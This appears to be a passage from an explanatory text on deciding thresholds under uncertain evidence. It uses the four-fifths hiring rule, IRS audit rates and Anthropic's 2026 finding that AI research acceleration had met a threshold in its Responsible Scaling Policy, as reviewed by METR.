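A disparity doesn't determine what to do either, even when the records are perfect. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can still defend the selection method by showing that it is job-related.

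The lender's system from the earlier example left 54 of the 100 applicants in group A and 74 of the 100 in group B unflagged. If being left unflagged counts as being selected, the ratio is 54/74, or 73%, which is below the 80% limit, so the system fails. But with so few people, the usual 95% range for that ratio runs from about 59% to 90%. That range includes 80%, so more data could reverse the verdict, just as better evidence about p could reverse the verdict on the $10 billion measure.

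Whether the IRS passes a four-fifths rule also depends on which outcome counts as selection. According to the lower estimates by Elzayn and colleagues, the IRS audits 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of everyone else. So 98.8% of Black taxpayers and 99.6% of the rest escape an audit, and these shares are close enough to pass easily. If the rule compares audit rates instead, the lower rate is only 35% of the higher, far below the required 80%. The rule was written for hiring, where people agree that being selected is good, but we can't determine from tax records which comparison is right for audits.

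Data also can't show that the limit should be 80% rather than 75% or 90%. The agencies had to choose a number, weighing the harm of missed discrimination against the burden of investigating innocent employers. The rule is useful because they published it in advance, so an employer can check whether it meets the limit before anyone accuses it of discrimination.

### A threshold met by expectation

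Anthropic recently had to apply one of its own published thresholds before the evidence was available. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would see without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

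At twice the normal rate, two years of progress happen in one. In the policy's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier versions. The company based its decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A document dated 9 November about its newest released model says, with some uncertainty, that the model doesn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the document concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

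The case for including expectations is that benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

Measurement hadn't settled the matter either. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, the nonprofit evaluator METR calculated from the company's private figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. A much cruder measurement would have been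 enough if the factor had been 1.2 or 4, but at 1.97 an error of 2% could change the answer.

By November the evidence was stronger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's later findings that Anthropic had already passed the threshold on observed progress, which had roughly doubled in a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. If Cotra is right, Anthropic could have reached the same decision without relying on a forecast.

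Most of the measures that Anthropic's policy attaches to the threshold would be useful even if the expectation proved wrong. The company plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and take on ambitious security projects. It also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, including a requirement for a strong argument that AI models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, but says it can't commit to following these standards alone. Acting on a false alarm would therefore take some money and staff time, while acting too late could leave the company without records of work that AI systems had already done.

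Unlike a forecast of extinction, this one has an outcome that people will be around to measure, but outsiders can't yet examine how Anthropic made the forecast. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Zinner reports that the redactions covered forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't name the models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects and by when, so outsiders would have nothing definite to score even after those models arrive.
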